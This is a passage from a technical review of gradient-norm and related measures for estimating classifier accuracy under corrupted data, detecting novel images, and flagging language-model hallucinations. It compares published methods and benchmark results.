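| Network in Network | Learning rate | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
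| Network in Network | Weight decay | −0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

When two ResNets differ only in learning rate, the one with the smaller gradient norm usually loses less accuracy on clean test images but more when those images are corrupted. The correlation between gradient norm and the loss from corruption is −0.54, which means the pattern holds in about 77% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The two effects largely cancel, so gradient norm correlates only weakly (0.18) with the total loss. If the networks differ in weight decay instead, both effects reverse. An engineer who tunes both settings together therefore has no fixed rule for whether a small gradient norm predicts a larger or smaller loss from corruption.

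The sign errors are consistent with this. For Network in Network on CIFAR-10-C, many of the 40 measures were close to chance or worse when the networks differed in learning rate, and more were reliable when the networks differed in weight decay. Nakai and colleagues recommend checking a measure on the setting the engineer is searching over.

A measure can have a weak correlation and still have fairly low regret, because the correlation compares close neighbours, while regret depends on finding one good network in a large group that includes some very bad ones. For the three-layer network, the correlation between the parameter-gradient norm and the total gap was only 0.05, averaged over all settings.

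### Extreme gradients around a single image

Noise and blur are accidental, but an attacker can search for the smallest change to an input that makes a network give the wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The steepest slope anywhere near the input matters more here than typical sensitivity, so extreme gradients are a natural statistic to use.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a bound on how far an input can move before its class changes. For each rival class,

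safe distance = (score of the predicted class − score of the rival) ÷ largest gradient norm of that difference nearby

and the smallest of these distances applies to the input. In the photograph example, with the two features treated as the input, the cat score exceeds the dog score by 1.26, and the difference changes by at most 0.42 per unit of distance. The safe distance is 3. For the fox it is 1.95 ÷ 0.65, which is also 3. This is correct, because lowering the first feature from 3 to 0 makes all three scores equal.

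Unlike the gradient of that tiny classifier, a deep network's gradient varies from point to point, and finding its true maximum is impractical. Weng and colleagues therefore sample gradients at random points around the image and use extreme value theory to estimate the maximum. They call the resulting estimate of the safe distance the CLEVER score. A successful attack, by contrast, shows only that some distance is large enough to change the answer. On networks including ResNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, the scores were in line with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed, and networks with either of two defences had higher scores.

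CLEVER and the tail ratio both depend on large gradients. The tail ratio divides them by the average gradient of other inputs, while CLEVER takes the input's own margin, the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up, and divides it by the extreme gradient. Doubling every weight in the final layer doubles both the margin and the gradient, so the CLEVER score stays the same, as it should when no prediction changes. The same doubling raised the tail ratio from 25 to 49.

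CLEVER's weak point is its reliance on sampled gradients, which can make its estimate of the safe distance far too large. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, and the estimated distance is as large as the method allows. But a pixel just below a rounding boundary needs only a small change to jump a whole level. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The bound itself is still sound, because it applies only to functions without such jumps.

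High confidence has a similar but milder effect on any gradient of the loss, which shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%. This happens whether or not a small change to the image could alter the prediction, so a low input-gradient norm on the training data can reflect confidence as well as stability. In the comparison by Nakai and colleagues, training cross-entropy alone had a regret of 0.195, so confidence may account for part of the input-gradient norm's result.

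### The geometry of the features

Measures that don't use gradients are also candidates for this purpose. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a poster at ICLR 2026, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues study the features that feed the final layer. The features of all the pictures in one class, such as dogs, form a cloud. One of their main markers is the effective dimension of these clouds, roughly the number of independent directions in which pictures of the same class differ.

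They trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and amounts of weight decay, froze the features, and fitted a new final layer to CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. Networks with a higher effective dimension generally did better on the new classes. Across five architectures, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, while those for accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.12 to 0.76. (One sentence on the poster gives the opposite direction, but the plots and the rest of the text agree that too low a dimension is the warning sign.)

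Chou and colleagues took 20 popular ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights, and predicted which set would transfer better to nine other datasets. Their markers were right 73.02% of the time, compared with 37.22% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

The second figure is well below 50%, so it is a weak baseline. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, so always choosing the older weights would have been right about 63% of the time. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the markers' advantage over that rule is about ten points, compared with 36 over the second figure. In the poster's table, the older weights also have the higher dimension in nearly every pair, so choosing by the markers mostly meant choosing the older weights.

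The task also differs, because fitting a new final layer on labelled examples tests whether the features contain useful information, while a monitored network keeps its old final layer and classes. Neither study includes the other's measures, so their results do not show whether feature geometry or gradients would better predict accuracy on foggy images.

### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data

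The measures above give one value per network, computed before deployment, and that value stays the same however bad the incoming data become. Estimating current accuracy requires a score that uses the incoming data, together with some assumption about how they have changed. Xie and colleagues call their gradient score for this purpose GdScore. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the whole unlabelled test set, keeping each image's features and probabilities.
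2. Give each image its predicted label if the confidence is above 0.5, and otherwise a label drawn at random.
3. Compute the last-layer gradient for each image with this label, and average the gradients over the test set.
4. Raise the absolute value of every slope to the power 0.3, add up the results, and raise the total to the power 1/0.3.

A high score should mean low accuracy.

The unusual power in the last step makes the score sensitive to how many weights have a non-zero slope. For example, a gradient with 100 slopes of 0.1 scores about 460,000 times higher than one with a single slope of 1, although both have an ordinary length of 1. Xie and colleagues tried a range of powers and found that higher powers, which give more weight to the largest slopes, made the estimates worse. This finding concerns extremes across weights, so it doesn't show whether extremes across inputs are useful.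 But GdScore is not a tail statistic. It isn't scale-free either, since doubling every slope doubles the score.

### Results against other estimators

Xie and colleagues compared GdScore with eight other estimators on 11 benchmarks, using two ResNets and a wider variant. Most of the benchmarks consist of corrupted images, and each test set has one corruption at one severity. Living-17 and Entity-30 group ImageNet's classes into broader categories and also test the network on kinds of animal or object missing from its training data. Office-31 and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects from different sources, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals.

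The table shows the average R-squared between score and accuracy for eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average confidence | Best other estimator | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.972 (Dispersion Score) | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.985 (ProjNorm) | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | 0.981 | 0.980 (ProjNorm) | 0.986 |
| Living-17 | 0.907 | 0.948 (ATC) | 0.930 |
| Entity-30 | 0.781 | 0.955 (rotation) | 0.959 |
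| Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.832 (rotation) | 0.837 |
| Office-31 | 0.493 | 0.622 (Dispersion Score) | 0.608 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.944 | 0.984 (Fréchet distance) | 0.998 |

The competing methods use different information. The Dispersion Score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space. ProjNorm trains the network further on the test images, using its own predictions as labels, and measures how far the weights move. ATC counts the images for which the network's certainty passes a threshold set on data similar to the training set. The rotation method measures how well the network predicts the angle by which an image has been rotated. The Fréchet distance compares the features of training and test images.

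GdScore is the best or close to it on every benchmark in the table, and no other method there is as consistent. However, its lead over the best alternative is often tiny, and on three of these benchmarks it has no lead. On six benchmarks, Xie and colleagues also tested a newer method, the nuclear norm of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which is high when predictions are confident and spread across many classes. It reached between 0.98 and 0.99 on Entity-13 and Entity-30, ahead of GdScore's 0.966 and 0.959, but did worse on Office-Home, at 0.730.

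If accuracy varies across test sets with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the fitted line has a typical error of 15 × √(1 − R²) points. On ImageNet, the error is 1.8 points for GdScore and 2.1 for average confidence, a difference that few operators would notice. On CIFAR-10, the errors are 2.6 and 4.3 points. On Office-31, they are 9.4 and 10.7 points, too large for either score to be of much use.

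The differences between methods are also about as large as some unexplained variation in GdScore's own results. In the main comparison, GdScore had an R-squared of 0.971 with the smaller ResNet on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In a separate experiment on the choice of layer, apparently with the same network and benchmark, the last-layer score reached 0.986. This 0.015 difference is three times GdScore's lead over average confidence on ImageNet.

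The same experiment supports using the last layer alone. Gradients from the first block of the ResNet gave 0.880, and those from all layers gave 0.983, slightly below the last layer's value. For a vision transformer, the last layer gave 0.948 and no block exceeded 0.953.

### Where the estimates become fragile

The results on natural changes rest on very few data points. Xie and colleagues trained one network on each of Office-31's three image sources and tested it on the other two, so the R-squared of 0.608 describes a line through six points from three networks. The correlation therefore mixes differences between networks with differences between datasets. For Camelyon17, the rank correlations for individual networks are all either 0.5 or 1, which is what three test sets would produce, and a near-perfect fit to three points is weak evidence.

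The confidence threshold matters much more on Office-31 than on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With the smaller ResNet on corrupted CIFAR-10, R-squared stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for every threshold from 0 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0, every image gets its predicted label, so the random labels used at higher thresholds add very little on this benchmark. On Office-31, R-squared was 0.495 at a threshold of 0, 0.685 at 0.4, 0.667 at 0.5, 0.451 at 0.7 and 0.114 at 0.8.

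Xie and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.5 as the best choice, which is true on CIFAR-10 but not quite on Office-31. More importantly, an operator cannot tell which benchmark the incoming data resemble. Choosing the threshold by experiment would require labelled examples of the change the operator is trying to detect.

Poor calibration may be part of the reason. The threshold sorts images by confidence, which in the Office-31 test had little to do with the chance of being right. The network, trained on one source of pictures and tested on another, had an average gap of 44 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smaller ResNet's average gap was 3 points even with the strongest brightness corruption.

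The score can also fall while the outputs get worse. Suppose a network has three classes with separate features, so their gradients do not cancel, and consider the L1 norm for simplicity. If each output gives 98% to one class and 1% to each of the others, the score is 0.04 (in units of feature size). If the probabilities shift to 60%, 25% and 15%, the score rises to 0.80. If they shift further, to 40%, 35% and 25%, the method uses random labels, whose average approaches a uniform target, and the score drops to 0.17. An operator would see this drop as a partial recovery. With 1,000 classes and the same three probabilities, the score would rise to 1.99, because the outputs are still far from uniform. Tasks with two classes avoid the problem, since confidence never drops below 0.5.

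The theory behind GdScore does not rule out such cases. Xie and colleagues prove that, on the same data, the losses of two versions of the final layer differ by at most the larger of their gradient norms times the distance between their weights. This limits how quickly the loss can change as the weights change, but not how high the loss can be.

A second theorem bounds the gradient norm with true labels by the average of the feature size times (1 minus the probability of the true class). The proof leaves out the slopes for the other classes, so the stated bound is too low. For the photograph of a cat, the bound is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, but the sum of the absolute slopes is 4.2. Doubling the bound corrects this, but it still applies only to gradients computed with true labels, which the operator does not have.

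### Accuracy, average size and the tail

Xie and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' score for spotting novel images, which uses a uniform target. With the smaller ResNet, its R-squared was 0.951 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.972 for GdScore, and 0.964 on Entity-30, compared with 0.970 for GdScore. The gaps were largest on Office-31 (0.596 compared with 0.675) and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (0.894 compared with 0.971). The uniform-target score should fall as images become unfamiliar and GdScore should rise, but this difference doesn't affect R-squared because a fitted line can slope either way.

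Huang and colleagues compute a separate gradient norm for each image, so their score for a whole test set is presumably the average of these norms. If so, their result is the most direct evidence available on how per-sample gradient norms relate to accuracy under corruption, and the useful information is in the norms' overall size. The tail ratio removes that information because it divides by the average norm.

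To see how this affects an accuracy estimate in the example of the 200 cameras, suppose the classifier correctly classifies 98% of clean images and 50% of dirty ones, with the same gradient norms as before.

| Share of dirty images | Accuracy | Mean norm | Tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2% | 97% | 0.021 | 48 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

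Accuracy and the mean gradient norm are exactly linearly related, because both are averages over the same mixture of images. The tail ratio changes most when accuracy has hardly changed. Because it has the same value at 98% accuracy as at 50%, no fitted curve could convert it into an accuracy estimate.

At 2%, the ratio does reveal a fault that has lowered accuracy by only one point so far, and an operator may well want to know about one bad camera before the number reaches forty.

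## Gradient norms as detectors of novel inputs in image classifiers

Once an operator suspects that one camera is faulty, they need to find the images whose labels should not be trusted. This requires a score for each image, such as a per-sample gradient norm. Researchers have mostly tested such scores on photographs of things outside the network's classes.

### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm, their last-layer score with a uniform target, on a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. A low score marks an image as novel. The novel images, all from classes that ImageNet lacks, were plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surfaces from Textures.

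One competing method was the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores, which is high when the network gives at least one class a high score. Another was the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.7% | 0.863 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.827 |
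| Largest probability | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.7% | 0.620 |

GradNorm clearly outperformed the other methods, but it still failed to flag more than half of the novel images. On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, its FPR95 was 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for energy, though its AUROC was less than one point higher.

GradNorm's result depends heavily on how the norm is computed. Its FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 69.4% with gradients from all parameters, and to 73.5% with gradients from the first block of layers. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm raised it to 76.8%, which is worse than the energy score. Huang and colleagues suggest that squaring gives too much weight to the largest gradient entries. GradNorm's advantage therefore may not carry over to a tail ratio built from L2 norms.

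Using the predicted label as the target worked much worse than using a uniform target, because the differences in the output term and feature size then offset each other. Even after Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the score, FPR95 on SUN was about 95%, the rate random scores would give and 48 points higher than with a uniform target.

GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Tripling the width of the 101-layer ResNet raised the FPR95 from 55.8% to 66.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method suits networks of moderate size.

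### Confidence and feature size

The last-layer norm is exactly the output term times the feature size, so it contains no information beyond those two numbers. Igoe and colleagues tested how much the multiplication adds. They took networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and showed each one images from the other two datasets, for six pairs of training and test datasets.

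On these small datasets, GradNorm's output term alone had an average AUROC of 0.935. The largest softmax probability, a confidence measure that every classifier already produces, did nearly as well at 0.932. Multiplying the output term by feature size, as last-layer GradNorm does, lowered the average to 0.906. The version with all layers had 0.892.

Results for individual dataset pairs vary widely around the average. Including feature size raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 when the CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, but lowered it from 0.811 to 0.735 when the house-number network was tested on MNIST digits. An operator would have to know in advance whether including feature size would help or hurt.

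On ImageNet, feature size was clearly useful. The output term alone had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm. But Igoe and colleagues got 0.879 by multiplying feature size by the energy score, which involves no gradient. This product beat GradNorm on all four collections. A different measure of feature size raised the figure to 0.917, but they chose that measure using the test images, so the gain is probably overstated.

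Igoe and colleagues also tested the gradient norm averaged over all possible labels, weighted by the network's own probabilities. It did well on the small datasets (0.925) but badly on ImageNet (0.694). They had no firm explanation. One possible reason is that the two factors offset each other, as they do with the predicted label.

These results suggest that GradNorm works because it combines confidence with feature size. To show that gradients carry additional information, researchers would have to rule out this explanation. One test could match familiar and novel images on output probabilities and feature size, then check whether their full-network gradient norms still differ. Last-layer norms would not differ, because they depend only on the matched quantities. Researchers could also fit a detector on confidence, energy and feature measures, then check whether adding the gradient score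 improves detection of kinds of novel image not used in the fitting.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Igoe and colleagues report such a test. The poor results for all-layer norms are discouraging but not conclusive, because a single norm combines layers whose gradients differ greatly in size and could hide a useful signal from one of them. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but doubt that existing methods extract any that can't be obtained more easily in other ways.

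### Direction, prototypes and subspaces

A norm discards a gradient's direction. El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *GROOD*, use both length and direction. Their method also changes what the gradient is taken with respect to, replacing the network's weights with a reference point in feature space:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class to get one prototype per class.
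2. Build an extra prototype to stand for novel inputs. Halfway mixtures between training images and the prototype of each image's second most likely class supply the synthetic features. The method discards those too close to a real class and averages the rest.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its features to every prototype and turn the negative distances into probabilities with softmax. Let q be the probability of the novel prototype.
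4. Compute the gradient of the loss for a familiar class with respect to the position of the novel prototype.
5. Score the image by the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient of any training image. A large distance indicates a novel image.

If h is the image's feature vector and m is the novel prototype, the gradient in step 4 is

q × (h − m) ÷ length of (h − m)

The gradient has length q and points from the prototype towards the image's features. If two images both have q = 0.3 but lie in perpendicular directions from the prototype, their gradients have the same length but are 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, apart, so the method can separate the images.

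On CIFAR-10, the full method had an AUROC of 0.912 for novel images that resemble the training data and 0.938 for very different ones. With only the L1 norm of the same gradient, the AUROCs were 0.894 and 0.924. Using direction and nearest-neighbour search therefore raised the AUROC by 0.018 and 0.014, respectively.

El Araby and colleagues also compare the method with the plain distance to the novel prototype, which scored only 0.799 and 0.843, and infer that gradients capture richer information than distances. This comparison favors gradients because the full method also uses the class prototypes and the whole training set. KNN, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images, is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.906 and 0.930, within a point of GROOD. The gradient formula also contains only features and prototypes, so GROOD is better described as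 a new way to compare features than as evidence of information in the weight gradients.

The extra prototype's similarity to the real novel inputs matters more. When El Araby and colleagues built it from 100 images of exactly the kind to be detected, AUROC on the novel images that most resemble ImageNet rose from 0.789 to 0.910, but in production nobody knows beforehand what the novel inputs will look like.

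*GradOrth* (2023) projects gradients onto a subspace computed once from the trained network. For a last-layer gradient and a subspace of feature directions, this amounts to replacing the size of the features with the size of their part inside the subspace. The preprint reports an average FPR95 of 18.6% on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, though it attributes the figure to GradNorm, apparently by mistake. ASH-B, which prunes the network's activations, averages about four points worse but does better on Places.

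Other researchers look at curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the weights change. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured the trace of the curvature, which is the sum of the second derivatives over all weights. For a network trained on ImageNet, the trace was about 26,800 on familiar images, 46,500 on similar novel ones and 61,300 on very different ones. For CIFAR-10, it was about 2,900 on familiar images and 20,900 on similar novel ones. Per-image values also varied more among novel images.

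Curvature has one practical advantage over a gradient. In the final layer, the trace for cross-entropy is

Σp_k(1 − p_k) × Σh_i²

and the target has dropped out, so nobody needs to invent a label. But both factors are again functions of the output and the features, so curvature does not solve the problem of confident errors. Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, computes curvature with respect to the features instead of the weights, after partly normalising their size. They report an average AUROC 1.63 points higher than earlier methods.

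### Standing in independent benchmarks

Researchers who propose a detector choose which networks and competing methods to test, so common benchmarks are a better guide. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) evaluated about 40 methods under one protocol. The protocol divides novel images into near ones, which are hard to distinguish from the training data, and far ones, which are easier. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near images show objects from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones show digits, textures and scenes.

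The table gives AUROC for near and far images. The results for GROOD and the two vision transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T, come from El Araby and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Training data and network | GradNorm | Largest probability | KNN | GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.84 |
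| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.92 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.95 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 0.39 / 0.42 | – | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.91 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 0.48 / 0.35 | – | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.89 |

Among the four ResNet rows, GradNorm beats the largest predicted class probability only on images very different from the training data for ImageNet, the setting closest to its original test. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm is barely better than chance.

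This contradicts the original paper, where GradNorm averaged an AUROC of 0.931 on CIFAR-10. The two sets of far images differ, but both include house numbers, scenes and textures, on which Huang and colleagues reported an average of 0.909. The fourth dataset in OpenOOD is MNIST, and even if GradNorm had scored zero on it, its average on the other three could be no higher than 0.77. The gap therefore cannot come from the different datasets and is probably due to the networks. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20, which despite its name has about one fortieth as many weights as a ResNet-18. This fits their finding that GradNorm gets worse as networks grow.

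On vision transformers, GradNorm's AUROC is below 0.5 in all four cases, so novel images more often have larger gradients than familiar ones. Reversing the score would give ViT-B-16 an AUROC of only about 0.6. More seriously, the direction of the effect depends on the architecture, and an operator without examples of novel inputs cannot check it.

GradNorm did better than the largest probability in a second test by Zhang and colleagues, which counted corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's own classes as familiar. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near images because they rejected many of these pictures. GradNorm's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 on near images and from 0.90 to 0.83 on far ones, while that of the largest probability fell further, to 0.61 and 0.72.

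Training methods also affect detection. After training with PixMix, a form of data augmentation, the ImageNet network labelled this mixed set more accurately (57.3% instead of 54.4%), but GradNorm's AUROC on far images dropped from 0.83 to 0.70. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found similar interactions between training method and detector performance in 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways on ImageNet. They tested 21 detectors, of which GradNorm was the only gradient method, and no detector was best for every training method.

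Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly. To explain the decline, Krumpl and colleagues point to strong regularisation, such as training on mixtures of images, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the highest class scores. GradNorm depends on feature size and class scores, so an update that makes a classifier more accurate could make a gradient monitor worse at detecting novel inputs.

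Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and identified those statistically tied with the best in each setting. On fine-tuned vision transformers, GradNorm reached this top group once, when a network trained on TinyImageNet was tested on the most distant images. Replacing each image's features with a reconstruction from the main directions of variation in its predicted class raised that count to four. The gain came from cleaner features, which again suggests that the features matter more than the gradient.

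### Novelty and error

A perfect novelty detector would still miss most of an ordinary classifier's mistakes. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD misclassifies about 24% of familiar ImageNet images. Suppose it receives 10,000 images, 100 of which belong to unknown classes. It gives wrong answers for all 100 and for about 2,360 of the familiar images. Rejecting every novel image would remove only 4% of the wrong answers.

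A monitor can also reject an unusual input that the network handles correctly. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may recognise a drawing of a cat, and a monitor that rejects the drawing as novel discards a correct answer. This is a failure if the operator only wants to catch errors, but a team collecting new training data may want to see the drawing.

A single AUROC for novelty can hide how poorly a detector separates novel images from familiar images that the network misclassifies. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also report separate AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified familiar images. Suppose a network classifies 76% of familiar images correctly, and a detector separates novel images from the correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.90 but from the misclassified ones with only 0.45. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, a respectable 0.79, even though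 the detector tends to rate misclassified familiar images as more novel than the novel ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier separated novelty detection from error detection by comparing novel images only with correctly classified familiar ones, and by testing error detection only on familiar images. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding errors in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Other kinds of score mostly did better on novel images. In convolutional networks, these were scores based on the margins between classes and, for images less like the familiar ones, on the geometry of the features. Vision transformers did well with scores that measure how poorly the main directions of the training features reconstruct an image.

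GradNorm's ImageNet results concern images from unknown classes, so they do not show that feature size helps to find misclassified images from known classes. An operator who mainly wants to catch such errors therefore has little reason to replace the largest class probability with a gradient norm.

### What a window would show

Krumpl and colleagues describe production traffic as a mixture of familiar and novel inputs in unknown proportions. How the tail ratio would change with the proportion of novel inputs depends on how strongly novelty affects each image's gradient norm. Suppose the gradient norms of familiar images are lognormally distributed with s = 0.5, and those of novel images follow a distribution of the same shape but are typically 2.1 times larger or smaller. A threshold on these norms would have an AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR95 of 55%, almost exactly GradNorm's averages on ImageNet.

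The last two columns of the table show a much stronger effect, a 7.2-fold difference in curvature between novel and familiar images that Park and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. Gradient norms may not differ as much.

| Share of novel inputs | Novel norms 2.1 times larger | Novel norms 2.1 times smaller | Novel norms 7.2 times larger | Novel norms 7.2 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
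| 0.5% | 2.86 | 2.83 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| 5% | 3.17 | 2.87 | 7.39 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 3.37 | 3.37 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 100% | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.82 |

With the realistic factor of 2.1, 0.5% of novel traffic changes the ratio by only 1%, which is too small to detect in a window of 1,000 images, where the ratio's standard error is about 5%. If novel images have larger norms, 5% of novel traffic raises the ratio by 12%, a little over two standard errors. The mean rises by only 6%, but it gives a clearer warning because its standard error is below 2%.

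The ratio detects novel images even less well if they have smaller norms, as they do with GradNorm on ResNets. When 5% of traffic is novel, the ratio rises by less than 2%, because it measures the upper tail and the novel images are at the low end of the distribution. The 1st percentile would fall by 16%. At 50%, the ratio is the same whether the novel images have larger or smaller norms, since the two mixtures differ only in scale.

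The largest jump in the table, to 7.4, occurs when novel images make up 5% of traffic and have gradient norms 7.2 times larger. But with a difference that large, the score would separate individual images with an AUROC of 0.997, and the operator could simply look at the images it flags.

A simple alternative is to count the images rejected by a per-image threshold. With GradNorm's ImageNet figures and a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images, the rejected share is 5% when no images are novel, 7% when 5% are novel, 25% when half are and 45% when all are. Unlike the tail ratio, this share keeps rising as novel images become more common, provided the operator knows whether they have larger or smaller norms than familiar ones. It still responds weakly when novel images are rare. If they make up 0.5% of traffic, the rejected share rises by only 0.2 percentage points, and a window of about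 100,000 images would be needed for that rise to equal three standard errors.

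## Gradient signals of wrong answers in language models

GradNorm's tests used novel images, but several 2026 papers on language models deal directly with wrong answers. They use gradients to separate correct answers from hallucinations, which read well but are false.

### From one label to a string of tokens

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a choice from a vocabulary of many thousands. The loss for a whole answer adds up the losses of its T tokens:

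loss = −Σ ln p(token t, given the question and the earlier tokens)

Most methods compute the gradient with the model's own answer as the target. This is the text equivalent of using a classifier's predicted label, and it misses confident errors in the same way.

The gradient of the answer is the sum of the token gradients g_t, and its squared length is

Σ‖g_t‖² + Σ g_t · g_s (over all pairs of different tokens)

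For token gradients of given lengths, the total gradient is larger when they point in similar directions. If ten tokens each have a gradient of length 1, the total has length 10 when all the gradients point the same way and about 3.2 when they are perpendicular to one another. Either way, longer answers tend to have larger total gradients.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but tokens with small gradients then dilute the score. Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the token "Sydney" has a gradient of length 5. If the model answers with that one word, the average gradient has length 5. If it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the other five tokens have perpendicular gradients of length 0.1, the average has length 0.83, about one sixth as large for the same error.

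A single answer also has a distribution of gradient norms across its tokens, so in principle it has its own tail ratio. However, this ratio partly measures the answer's length. In an answer of well under 100 tokens, the 99th percentile is practically the largest value, which can be at most T times the mean, where T is the number of tokens. A one-token answer always has a ratio of 1, and the six-token sentence about Sydney has a ratio of 5.5, close to its maximum of 6.

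Pooling the tokens of all the answers in a window causes a different problem, because longer answers get more weight. If 99 answers have five tokens each and one has 500, the long answer supplies about half the tokens. To measure what share of answers is unusual, an operator first has to reduce each answer to one number.

### The plain norm on two sets of questions

Grünefeld and colleagues applied their squared gradient norm to text by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens and taking the gradient of that average. They tested it with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4 on two benchmarks. TriviaQA has trivia questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions.

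The table shows the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct. Output variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens and needs no gradient. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. P(True) is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its own answer is true.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
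|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Norm and output variance together | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The combined score is the best on TruthfulQA, but most of its performance comes from the output probabilities. Adding the gradient norm to output variance raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA it added 0.006, which could easily be chance. The gain on TruthfulQA came entirely from two models, Phi-4, where the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and OLMo, where it rose from 0.51 to 0.57. It fell slightly for both Llama models.

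Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the type of question. A model can be as confident in an incorrectly recalled fact as in a correct one, so uncertainty is a weak indicator of errors on TriviaQA. In a TruthfulQA question, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, a popular falsehood competes with several acceptable true answers, so an uncertainty measure has more conflict to detect.

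The results for individual models fit this explanation less well. The norm alone did better on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA for only two of the four models, and most of the difference in the averages comes from Phi-4, which scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA. The other three models averaged 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on TriviaQA. Phi-4's 0.42 is below chance even though each test fitted a small classifier that could learn whether larger or smaller norms went with errors.

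### Adding noise to expose confident errors

If a confident error has a small gradient, it may still differ from a fact in how the gradient reacts to a disturbance. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, start from the idea that a fact learned in many contexts lies in a flat region of the loss, where small changes matter little, while a memorised error lies in a sharp one. Their score, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), takes four steps:

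1. Let the model answer the question, then use a separate tagger to find the named entity in the answer, such as a person or place.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on the entity's tokens, with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
3. Add random noise to the question's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) and compute the gradient again, giving g′.
4. Multiply the length of g by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between g and g′.

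EPGS uses both the gradient's magnitude and how far noise turns it, and it needs no labelled errors. For example, a gradient of length 2 scores 1 if the noise turns it by 60 degrees, but only 0.03 if the turn is 10 degrees.

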